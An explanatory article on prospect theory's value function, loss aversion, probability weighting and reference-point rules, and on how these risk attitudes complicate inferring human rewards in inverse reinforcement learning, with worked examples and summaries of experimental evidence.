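# Prospect theory value functions and loss aversion in inverse reinforcement learning

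## Inferring an objective from risky choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's objective from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number attached to each step or outcome, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Economists face the same problem when they observe workers choosing between job offers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the further examples of physicians' treatment decisions and expert helicopter flying. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes from Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

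Most IRL methods assume that the agent cares only about expected reward, but people often choose differently when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory to describe these choices. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) built this description into IRL. It also proposed a smoothed version of prospect theory's value function, called the ℓ-prospect function, because the original causes numerical problems.

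### A decision process in miniature

IRL usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The transition probabilities are the chances of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

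A person is in a street near a stall that offers a bet on a coin toss. In the state "street", the person can go home for a reward of 0 or pay 1 to reach the stall. In the state "stall", the person can decline the bet for a reward of 0, or accept it and win 110 or lose 100 with equal probability. The person then goes home and the process ends. The reward is the money gained or lost, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

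The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the agent's valuation of taking that action and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected Q-value of the best next action

We work backwards from the bet. Accepting it has a Q-value of 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5, and declining it has a Q-value of 0. Paying to reach the stall therefore has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 0 for going home. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy with the highest expected reward here is to go to the stall and take the bet.

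An agent that does not know the odds can learn its Q-values by trial and error. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse than expected the step turned out:

temporal-difference error = reward received + γ × Q-value of the best next action − Q-value held before

It then moves the old Q-value a fraction of the way in that direction. Suppose the agent starts with a Q-value of 0 for accepting and moves one tenth of the way each time. A win produces an error of 110 and raises the Q-value to 11. A loss on the next visit produces an error of −100 − 11 = −111 and lowers it to −0.1. If the agent keeps trying every action and its steps shrink slowly enough, the Q-value settles at 5, where a win produces an error of +105 and a loss an error of −105, which cancel on average.

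### From behaviour back to reward

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard statement of the IRL problem in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir repeat it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. In a Markov decision process, this means inferring the reward from the policy and the transition probabilities.

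Observed choices almost never identify a single reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. Someone who accepts a bet reveals only that accepting is at least as good for them as declining. A reward of 110 for winning could explain that choice, but so could a reward of 500 or a reward of zero for every outcome. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep a probability distribution over the candidate rewards and update it with each observed action.

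Both remedies need an account of how behaviour follows from reward, and since people make mistakes, a strict rule of "always the best action" breaks down at the first slip. The common substitute is the noisy-choice rule, or Boltzmann rule:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β·Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent's choices depend on the Q-values. (Kang, like Rawat and Rust, uses β for the discount factor, which is γ here.) With β = 0, the agent picks at random. With β = 0.1, the person at the stall accepts the bet about 62% of the time, and with β = 1, more than 99% of the time.

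Two different models of the agent lead to this formula. In one, the agent always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. In the other, the agent receives a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so an observer could not distinguish them from any record of states and actions. Both also use a smoothed maximum to compute the Q-values, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar use the ordinary maximum and add noise only when the agent acts.

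### What a refused bet does to the inference

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The bet at the stall has an expected value of +5. A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles by expected value alone.

Expected utility theory allows for other attitudes to risk because the agent converts each amount of money x into a utility u(x) before averaging. If u is a straight line, the agent is still risk-neutral. If u flattens as the amounts grow, the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers receiving the gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble. If u steepens, the agent is risk-seeking. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble, so for a risk-averse agent it is below the expected value.

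In an example from *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), a person can take €50 for sure or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Suppose the odds are even, so that the gamble's expected value is €75, and utility is the square root of the total money in hand. With an empty wallet, the gamble's certainty equivalent is €37.50, so the person takes the sure €50. With €1,000 already in the wallet, the certainty equivalent rises to about €73.70, so the same person takes the gamble. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to follow this pattern, which fits poorly with the usual IRL set-up because the best action depends on past winnings as well as the present state.

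Now suppose the person at the stall refuses the bet nine times out of ten, as many people would. An observer who assumes risk neutrality assigns a Q-value of 5 to accepting and 0 to declining. Under the noisy-choice rule, the better action is always at least as likely as the worse one, so no value of β predicts refusal more than 50% of the time. The best fit is β = 0, which means that the person chooses at random. An observer who used β = 0 for other decisions would absurdly predict that the person turns down a free gift of 100 half the time.

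The other option is to distort the reward. An observer who holds β at 0.1 can reproduce the nine refusals in ten by adding a penalty of about 27 for accepting, as if the person disliked the stall. This fits the record perfectly, but the predictions fail when the offer changes. If the stall gave a sure 20 to anyone who accepted, the observer would expect the person to turn it down two times out of three. If the stakes rose tenfold, to a win of 1,100 or a loss of 1,000, the expected value would rise to 50, and the observer would expect the person to accept nine times out of ten. But someone who refused the small bet because of the risk is unlikely to accept the large one.

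A curved utility function can account for the refusal of a single bet, but it has implausible consequences if the person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, a case that the economist Matthew Rabin analysed in 2000. Refusal means that the next 110 adds no more utility than the last 100 did. If u never steepens, an extra unit of money therefore loses at least one eleventh of its worth with each further 210 of wealth. After fifty such steps, or 10,500 of added wealth, it is worth less than a hundredth of what it was. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, reports that the same person must also refuse an even chance of winning $1 billion or losing $1,000. The argument applies only if the person would refuse at every level of wealth, which nobody can observe directly, but even wealthy people seem reluctant. Collins also reports that 71% of a group of private-bank clients,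 whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a favourable bet. Prospect theory has a simpler explanation, that the person sees the 110 as a gain and the 100 as a loss and hardly considers total wealth.

Theorists have also studied how much a wrong model of behaviour harms IRL in general. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the noisy-choice rule is robust to many kinds of error in the model, while the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour is robust to none. The noisy-choice rule is not robust to the error in the stall, where the person ranks the two actions in the opposite order to the one the observer computed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These results are mathematical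 and don't establish how often such errors occur with people.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, had ten participants play a simulated driving game and fitted both a risk-neutral and a risk-sensitive model to their driving. The risk-sensitive model matched the behaviour more accurately, especially where a collision was possible. It used coherent risk measures, which range from risk neutrality to considering only the worst case, rather than prospect theory. The result is evidence against risk neutrality, though from only ten people in one game, and it does not favour any particular alternative.

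### Reward, risk attitude and forecast

An observer of the person at the stall might want to infer the person's reward or risk attitude, or to predict what the person will do next. The reward is what the person wants, which in this example is money. The risk attitude is how the person trades a chance of more against a chance of less.

A forecast can be accurate even when the inferred reward and risk attitude are wrong. The observer with the penalty of 27 has both wrong but predicts the refusals at the stall exactly, as long as the stall never changes its offer. Imitation learning, which copies the observed choices, would do as well. The reward and risk attitude become useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Economists could not learn the effect of a lower rate from past data because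 the rate had hardly varied, so they first estimated car owners' preferences and then computed how owners would respond to other taxes.

In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the reward represents the task, and a utility function applied to an episode's total reward represents the attitude to risk. An observer can try to learn the utility when the reward is known, the reward when the utility is known, or both at once, which they consider the hardest and most interesting case. They also prove that the utility function has no effect on the best policy when actions have certain outcomes. For example, anyone who prefers more money to less would accept a sure payment of 5, whether cautious or reckless. An observer can therefore learn about risk attitude only from risky choices, but these also reflect the reward, so the observer can mistake one for the other.

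The term "value function" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it usually means V(s), the discounted reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. In prospect theory, it means v(y), the function that turns a gain or loss y into subjective value. Ratliff and Mazumdar use the term for v while also writing V* and Q* for the reinforcement-learning quantities, and they add a "valuation function", which assigns one number to a random outcome in place of the expectation. Here v is always the prospect value function, and V is the expected return of a state. For a risk-neutral person at the stall, V is the single number 5. The function v takes one gain or loss at a time, +110 or −100, and returns how good or bad the person finds it.

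## The prospect value function and its reference point

With y0 as the reference point, Ratliff and Mazumdar write the prospect value function as:

v(y) = k+ × (y − y0)^ζ+ if y is above y0

v(y) = −k− × (y0 − y)^ζ− if y is at or below y0

An outcome exactly at y0 has a value of zero. The exponents ζ+ and ζ− set the curvature on each side of y0, and the scale parameters k+ and k− multiply the result. When the exponents are equal, the ratio k−/k+ is the loss-aversion coefficient λ, which measures how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Multiplying k+ and k− by the same positive number does not change which option is preferred, so economists usually set k+ to 1 and write λ in place of k−.

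The person at the stall refused an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. Suppose y0 is the money they have now, both exponents are 0.88 and λ is 2.25, which are common estimates for people. Winning is then worth 62.6 and losing is worth −129.5. The average is −33.4, compared with 0 for declining, so the person refuses, and the observer no longer needs a penalty for accepting. The observer also avoids the two bad forecasts that came with the penalty, because with this v the person takes a sure 20 and still refuses the bet when the stakes rise tenfold.

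### What the exponents do

An exponent below 1 flattens the curve as outcomes move away from the reference point, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Psychologists call this diminishing sensitivity. For example, the difference between winning 100 and 200 seems larger than the difference between winning 1,100 and 1,200.

If all the outcomes of a gamble are on the same side of the reference point, the exponent alone determines the attitude to risk. The table gives the certainty equivalents of an even chance of winning 200 or nothing, and of the same gamble with a loss of 200 instead.

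| Exponent | Even chance of winning 200 | Even chance of losing 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| 1 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 141 | −141 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the person would give up an even chance of winning 200 for any sure amount above 50, which is risk-averse. The same exponent makes the person risk-seeking for losses. An even chance of losing 200 is only as bad as losing 50 for sure, so the person would rather gamble than pay 100. With an exponent of 2, the person is risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses. The scale parameters do not affect these amounts because they multiply the values of the gamble and the sure amount by the same factor.

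With exponents of 1, which Ratliff and Mazumdar describe as risk-neutral, a person is risk-neutral about gambles that stay on one side of the reference point. Their attitude to a gamble that can end on either side also depends on the scale parameters. If both exponents are 1 and λ is 2.25, the bet at the stall is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 225 = −57.5, so the person still refuses it.

### Matched choices between gains and losses

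Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people the same choice twice, once with gains and once with losses. In the best-known pair, 95 people chose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has a higher expected value of 3,200, but 80% of people took the sure 3,000. When the amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for sure, even though the gamble loses more on average. The money was hypothetical, but 3,000 Israeli pounds was about what a typical Israeli family then earned in a month.

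Three other pairs had the same design. The table gives the share of people who chose the larger but less likely amount.

| Larger, less likely amount | Smaller, more likely amount | Chose the larger when winning | Chose the larger when losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 for sure | 20% | 92% |
| 4,000 at 20% | 3,000 at 25% | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 at 45% | 3,000 at 90% | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 0.2% | 73% | 30% |

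The majority preference reversed in every pair, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. A general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain this, because it would have led people to accept the sure loss of 3,000. A curve that flattens in both directions from a reference point can explain why people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but not why they seek risk with gains when the chances are small, as in the second and fourth rows.

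These percentages come from small groups of students and university staff. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the amounts only for current local currencies. With all countries pooled, the results replicated for 94% of the questions. They also replicated for 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to argue for the theory. On the question that did not replicate, the answers split 51% to 49%.

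When Ruggeri and colleagues analysed each country separately, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and 81% were statistically significant in the original direction. Replication rates ranged from 69% to 94% between countries, but from 15% to 100% between questions. People therefore seem to prefer the same options as in 1979 on most questions, but majorities as large as 92% are probably not typical. Like the original study, the replication used single hypothetical choices, so it supports the general pattern but not any particular formula.

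### The 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the parameters of v from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts then narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest rejected. Each student did this over three sessions for 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses. Eight further problems, most of them mixing gains with losses, provided the evidence on loss aversion.

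Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the parameters separately for each student. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. An exponent of 0.88 bends the curve only slightly, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84.

If v is a power function, then multiplying every outcome of a gamble by some number also multiplies its certainty equivalent by that number. The students' answers roughly fit this prediction. Their median certainty equivalents for an even chance of winning $50, $100 and $200 were 42%, 36% and 38% of the prize.

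Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the general pattern than on the parameter estimates, because fitting a formula tests the theory and the formula together. Individual answers were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between students' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions. Students who were more risk-averse for gains tended to be more risk-seeking for losses, but these correlations were weak, and Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. This supports separate exponents for gains and losses, as in Ratliff and Mazumdar's formula, because an observer can learn little about how someone handles possible losses from how they handle possible gains.

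The medians have nevertheless become standard settings. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) lists them as typical values in a study of simulated games between AI agents and human players. The simulated people in such work have the median values for students from 1992, but perhaps few real people have all of those values at once.

### Probability weighting

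With these estimates, an even chance of 100 or nothing has a value of 0.5 × 100^0.88 = 28.8. The sure amount with the same value, called the certainty equivalent, is 28.8^(1/0.88), or about 45.5. For an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, λ cancels and the certainty equivalent is about −45.5. The students' median certainty equivalents were 36 and −42, so they were more risk-averse for gains and more risk-seeking for losses than v alone predicts.

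The theory attributes the difference to probability weighting, which means that people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Tversky and Kahneman used the function

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where p is the true probability and c is a parameter. If c is 1, w(p) equals p. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and with values like these people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. An even chance of a gain, for example, receives a weight of 0.42, while a 5% chance receives a weight of 0.13. People are most sensitive to changes near impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% matters more to them than raising it from 30% to 40%.

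The table compares the certainty equivalents for a chance of winning or losing $100. The last column holds the students' median answers.

| Gamble | Expected value | v alone | v with weighting | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 14 |
| 50% chance of winning 100 | 50 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 36 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 94.3 | 76.9 | 78 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −3.3 | −8.3 | −8 |
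| 50% chance of losing 100 | −50 | −45.5 | −40.8 | −42 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −94.3 | −83.1 | −84 |

Some agreement is expected, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to these same students. But the students valued a 5% chance of winning at more than its expected value, while v alone predicts that they would value it at less. If the exponent is below 1 and outcomes are weighted by their true probabilities, a person is risk-averse for every gain and risk-seeking for every loss. The students were mostly risk-averse for likely gains and risk-seeking for likely losses, but risk-seeking for unlikely gains and risk-averse for unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed it in full. People show the same attitudes to unlikely gains and losses when they buy lottery tickets and insurance.

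### Cumulative prospect theory

The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately, so it can overvalue gambles with many outcomes. Suppose a person can choose between $100 for sure and a lottery with twenty equally likely prizes, all slightly below $100. The lottery is worse whatever happens. But each prize has a 5% chance and receives a weight of 0.13, so the weights add up to about 2.6, and the theory values the lottery at more than twice as much as the sure $100. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before weighing the rest.

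Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1992, removes the problem by ranking the outcomes first. The weight of a gain is the difference between two weighted probabilities:

weight of a gain = w+(chance of doing at least this well) − w+(chance of doing better)

For a loss, the rule is the same with "badly" in place of "well":

weight of a loss = w−(chance of doing at least this badly) − w−(chance of doing worse)

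The value of the gamble is the sum, over all outcomes y, of v(y) times the weight of y. In the lottery with twenty prizes, the weights now add up to 1, and the lottery is worth less than the sure $100.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. A player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. Each outcome has a probability of one sixth, or 0.167. With the median estimates, the best outcome, winning $6, gets a weight of w+(1/6) = 0.24. Winning $4 gets w+(1/3) − w+(1/6) = 0.10, and winning $2 gets 0.08. The worst outcome, losing $5, gets 0.23, while losing $3 gets 0.12 and losing $1 gets 0.10. The best and worst outcomes therefore get more weight than their probability of 0.167, and the other four get less. The six weights add up to about 0.87. They need not add up to 1 when a gamble contains both gains and losses, because CPT weights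 the two separately.

### Using the prospect value function alone

Although Ratliff and Mazumdar mention that people are known to weight probabilities, their agent applies v to outcomes and uses the true probabilities. Such a model keeps the reference point, the curvature and loss aversion, but it cannot produce the fourfold pattern with any choice of exponents.

In the 1979 choices, most people took 3,000 for sure over 4,000 at 80%. If people combine v with true probabilities, this means that v(3,000) is larger than 0.8 × v(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the choice between 3,000 at 25% and 4,000 at 20%, so they should again prefer the 3,000, but 65% chose the 4,000. No v combined with true probabilities is consistent with both majority choices, and expected utility theory fails for the same reason.

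Combining the 1992 exponents with true probabilities also mispredicts how most people answered the best-known question of 1979. With an exponent of 0.88, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 3% more than a sure 3,000, so the model predicts that people will gamble, but four in five chose the sure amount. The exponent would have to be below about 0.78 for the model to predict that choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's model, much of people's caution about likely gains comes from probability weighting, and the rest comes from the slight curve of v.

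Fitting v without probability weighting will therefore give a different exponent from fitting it with weighting. To match the students' value of $36 for an even chance of $100, v alone needs an exponent of about 0.68 instead of 0.88. With that exponent, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $1.20, but the students valued it at $14. The fitted exponent partly reflects probability weighting, so the curve works for probabilities near those in the data and fails for rare events. An exponent from an IRL model without weighting is not comparable with the 0.88 estimated in 1992.

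Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. One learning program modeled their choices with expected utility, and another used CPT and estimated its parameters along with the reward. The CPT program chose actions closer to what the simulated people wanted when they followed CPT, but the simpler program did better when they followed expected utility because it had fewer parameters to learn. The experiment is preliminary and included no real people. It also introduced v and the weighting at the same time, so it does not measure the effect of leaving out the weighting alone.

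### Choosing the reference point

The formula for v uses a reference point, y0, but does not specify how to find it. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz measured gains and losses from a person's "customary wealth" but admitted that he had no formula for calculating it. The choice of reference point matters because moving it can reverse a decision even when the monetary outcomes stay the same.

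Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1979 that people's choices depend on gains and losses relative to a reference point. They told one group of about 70 people to imagine having received 1,000, then to choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure amount. They told a second group of about the same size to imagine having received 2,000, then to choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% chose to gamble. Both groups were choosing between a final amount of 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so a utility function of final wealth would give them the same preference.

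The prospect value function reproduces the switch when only y0 changes. The calculation uses an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and true probabilities. When y0 is 1,000, the sure 1,500 is a gain of 500 with a value of 237, and the gamble has a value of 218, so the person in the example takes the sure option. When y0 is 2,000, the sure 1,500 is a loss of 500 with a value of −534, and the gamble has a value of −491, so the person rejects the sure option.

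The wording of this experiment set the reference point from which people judged gains and losses. People aren't given a reference point in ordinary life, and theorists have proposed several rules for determining which one they use.

The simplest rule sets the reference point at the status quo, what the person has at the time of the choice. For the person at the stall, this makes y0 zero, so every win is a gain. The rule cannot explain why someone who expected a 10% pay rise is disappointed with 5%.

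People may instead compare outcomes with what they expected. In Kőszegi and Rabin's (2006) model, the reference point is the person's rational expectation, which can be a probability distribution over outcomes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, explain one version of this with a gamble that has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing. The person compares each possible result with each result they could have expected. They have a 25% chance of winning 100 after expecting nothing, a gain of 100, and a 25% chance of getting nothing after expecting 100, a loss of 100. In the remaining 50% of cases, the result matches the expectation.

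Kőszegi and Rabin also add the ordinary value of the money to the gains and losses. Without it, a person who fully expected whatever they chose would be indifferent between a sure 1 and a sure 1,000, because neither would be a gain or a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent similarly measures each step against its own forecast, because it applies v to temporal-difference errors.

A goal can also serve as the reference point. A driver who wants to earn 200 today may see 150 as a loss of 50, even though it is 150 more than they had in the morning. Because v is convex below the goal and concave above it, the driver may take risks to reach the goal and become cautious afterwards. Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1991 that aspirations, norms and comparisons with other people can influence the reference point. An observer cannot calculate a goal from the options on offer, unlike the status quo or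 an expected value.

Finally, people may measure gains and losses from the most they can be sure of getting. Under this rule, which Baillon and colleagues call MaxMin, a person finds the worst outcome of each option and takes the best of these as the reference point. The idea came partly from studies of medical decisions in which people chose between a guaranteed number of years of life and a gamble. When asked to think aloud, they most often described what they could gain or lose compared with the guaranteed years.

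The rules can imply different preferences between the same two gambles. Suppose a person can choose between a wide gamble, with an even chance of 100 or nothing, and a narrow gamble, with a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25. The table uses v with exponents of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and true probabilities.

| Rule | Reference point | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
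| Status quo | 0 | 28.8 | 23.9 | Wide |
| MaxMin | 25 | 3.2 | 7.8 | Narrow |
| Goal of 75 | 75 | −41.8 | −52.8 | Wide |
| Kőszegi and Rabin, with the money added | Each gamble itself | 32.0 | 30.2 | Wide |

Under MaxMin, the person can secure 25, so getting nothing from the wide gamble counts as a loss. Under a goal of 75, the narrow gamble can at best reach the goal, and only the wide gamble can exceed it. An observer who knew v exactly but assumed the wrong rule for the reference point would predict the wrong choice.

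### Which reference points people use

Baillon and colleagues tested six rules for setting the reference point on 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each person made 70 choices between gambles, which the experimenters selected so that the rules implied widely different reference points. One person in three then played one of their choices for real money. These participants won an average of 330 lei, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova, so the stakes were much higher than in most laboratory studies.

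The statistical model estimated each person's reference point together with their curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. It used the whole group's answers to stabilize the individual estimates. The table gives the estimated share of people who followed each rule.

| Rule | Reference point | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The participation fee already promised | 30% |
| MaxMin | The best of the options' worst outcomes | 30% |
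| Prospect itself | All the outcomes of the gamble, as in Kőszegi and Rabin | 20% |
| MinMax | The worst of the options' best outcomes | 10% |
| Expected value | The gamble's own average | 6% |
| Most likely outcome | The outcome with the highest probability | 1% |

The status quo and MaxMin each accounted for about 30% of people, with a standard deviation of six percentage points, so the experiment does not establish which is more common. Expectations of either kind accounted for roughly a quarter. Baillon and colleagues could assign 107 of the 139 people to a single rule with a probability of at least one half, and about 70% of those followed the status quo or MaxMin.

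The top of the ranking stayed the same under several changes to the model, but the share for expectations depended on probability weighting. When Baillon and colleagues removed weighting from the rules based on expectations and kept it for the others, the share for the prospect itself fell from 20% to 10%, and MaxMin rose to 44%. Kőszegi and Rabin's original model has no weighting, so it did worse than the weighted version that Baillon and colleagues used.

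Estimated loss aversion also differed between the groups. The median λ was 2.44 among people who used the expected value as their reference point and 0.50 among those who used MinMax, which would mean that the MinMax group weighted gains twice as heavily as losses. An observer who assigned everyone the same reference point would miss these differences or attribute them to something else.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about reference points in general. Every outcome was positive, so participants who used the status quo as their reference point never faced a loss, and their choices could not show how they weigh losses. Participants also made single decisions within a few minutes on a computer, which gave them little time to form expectations. Baillon and colleagues note that Kőszegi and Rabin intended the version tested here for decisions with a long delay before the outcome,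 such as buying insurance. The experiment did not test goals as reference points, because all six rules used only the amounts and probabilities on the screen.

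## Loss aversion and how it is encoded

Loss aversion makes the prospect value function v steeper below the reference point than above it. It often leads to risk aversion, but a person can be loss-averse and still seek risk. With the 1992 estimates, for example, the person at the stall refuses the bet but would rather face an even chance of losing 200 than pay 100.

Curvature describes how v bends within gains or within losses, while loss aversion compares v between the two. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. An agent who is risk-averse about every gamble must have a utility function that is concave everywhere, but loss aversion only requires the function to be steeper for losses than for gains, so the function can still be convex for losses.

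A kink at the reference point also affects choices over small stakes differently than a smooth bend does. The table shows how much each of two people would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing the stake. The first has a wealth of 10,000 and logarithmic utility, which is a smooth curve. The second has a value function v with exponents of 1 and a λ of 2.25, which is two straight lines that meet at a kink.

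| Stake | Smooth curve | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 278 |

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so the person with logarithmic utility is nearly risk-neutral about small bets. The person whose utility curve has a kink would pay 28% of the stake to avoid a bet, however small the stake is.

This person has exponents of 1 but is not risk-neutral, because k− and k+ differ. Ratliff and Mazumdar describe exponents of 1 as risk-neutral, but in the same paper they offer a function that captures risk sensitivity by multiplying gains by 1 − κ and losses by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. With a reference point of zero, this function is v with both exponents at 1, so it is a counterexample to their description. A κ of 0.385, for instance, gives a λ of 2.25. An IRL program that fixed the exponents at 1 but left k+ and k− free would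 therefore still be fitting loss aversion.

### Four definitions

Researchers have defined "steeper for losses" in several ways. The formulas below set y0 to zero, so x is the size of a gain or loss.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 condition for loss aversion is that −v(−x) is greater than v(x) for every x > 0. A person who meets it refuses every even chance of winning or losing the same sum. A stricter condition requires v to be steeper at −x than at x for every x > 0, so the person dislikes these bets more as the stake grows. *An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) defines loss aversion at the reference point alone, as the slope of v just below it divided by the slope just above it. Many applied papers report k−/k+, which compares a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit.

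When the exponents are equal, all four definitions agree. The loss is λ times as large as the gain at every x, and so is the slope. When the exponents differ, the ratio of loss to gain depends on the amount:

−v(−x) / v(x) = (k−/k+) × x^(ζ− − ζ+)

Suppose k− is 2, k+ is 1, ζ− is 0.9 and ζ+ is 0.7. The ratio is then 2x^0.2, which is about 1.26 when x is 0.1, 2 when x is 1, and about 5 when x is 100. It falls below 1 when x is under 1/32, so the person weighs gains that small more heavily than losses of the same size.

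| Definition | Condition for loss aversion | Result for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Matched amounts | −v(−x) is greater than v(x) for every x | Fails when x is below 1/32 |
| Matched slopes | v is steeper at −x than at x, for every x | Fails when x is below about 1/112 |
| Slopes at the reference point | The ratio is greater than 1 | The ratio is 0, the opposite of loss aversion |
| Scale parameters | k−/k+ is greater than 1 | The ratio is 2, so the person is loss-averse |

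If the exponents differ, x^(ζ− − ζ+) goes to zero at one end of the scale, so the condition on matched amounts fails for some amounts whatever the values of k− and k+. Vaidanis and Kountouris report that a power function meets this condition only if the exponents are equal and λ is above 1.

### The same parameters in different units

The numerical value of x depends on the unit of measurement, so if the exponents are unequal, the same four parameters describe different preferences in different units. The table applies these parameters to a gain and a loss of $10.

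| Unit | x | Weight of the loss relative to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Dollars | 10 | 3.2 |
| Cents | 1,000 | 8.0 |

An analyst who measures money in thousands of dollars might estimate a k−/k+ of 2 for a person who cares slightly more about winning $10 than about losing it. If the analyst measures in dollars instead, the same person's k−/k+ is 0.5. At $100, this person weighs the loss 1.26 times as heavily as the gain, but a reader who saw only the 0.5 would conclude that the person weighs gains more heavily than losses at every stake.

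Smaller gaps between the exponents also matter. If ζ− exceeds ζ+ by 0.05, a loss-to-gain ratio of 2 at one unit becomes 2.8 at a thousand units. This is a problem for IRL because the reward often has no natural unit and programmers rescale it for convenience. An observer can avoid the ambiguity by forcing the exponents to be equal, as many economists do, or by reporting the loss-to-gain ratio at a stated amount. Equal exponents may describe people poorly, however, because their attitudes to gains and losses are only weakly related.

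### What the slope at the reference point measures

Köbberling and Wakker's index does not depend on the unit of payment. It also separates loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion, which the conditions on matched amounts and matched slopes do not. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) shows that any strictly concave utility function meets both conditions. The person with logarithmic utility would therefore count as loss-averse, although their utility curve has no kink at their current wealth. The index gives every smooth curve a value of 1.

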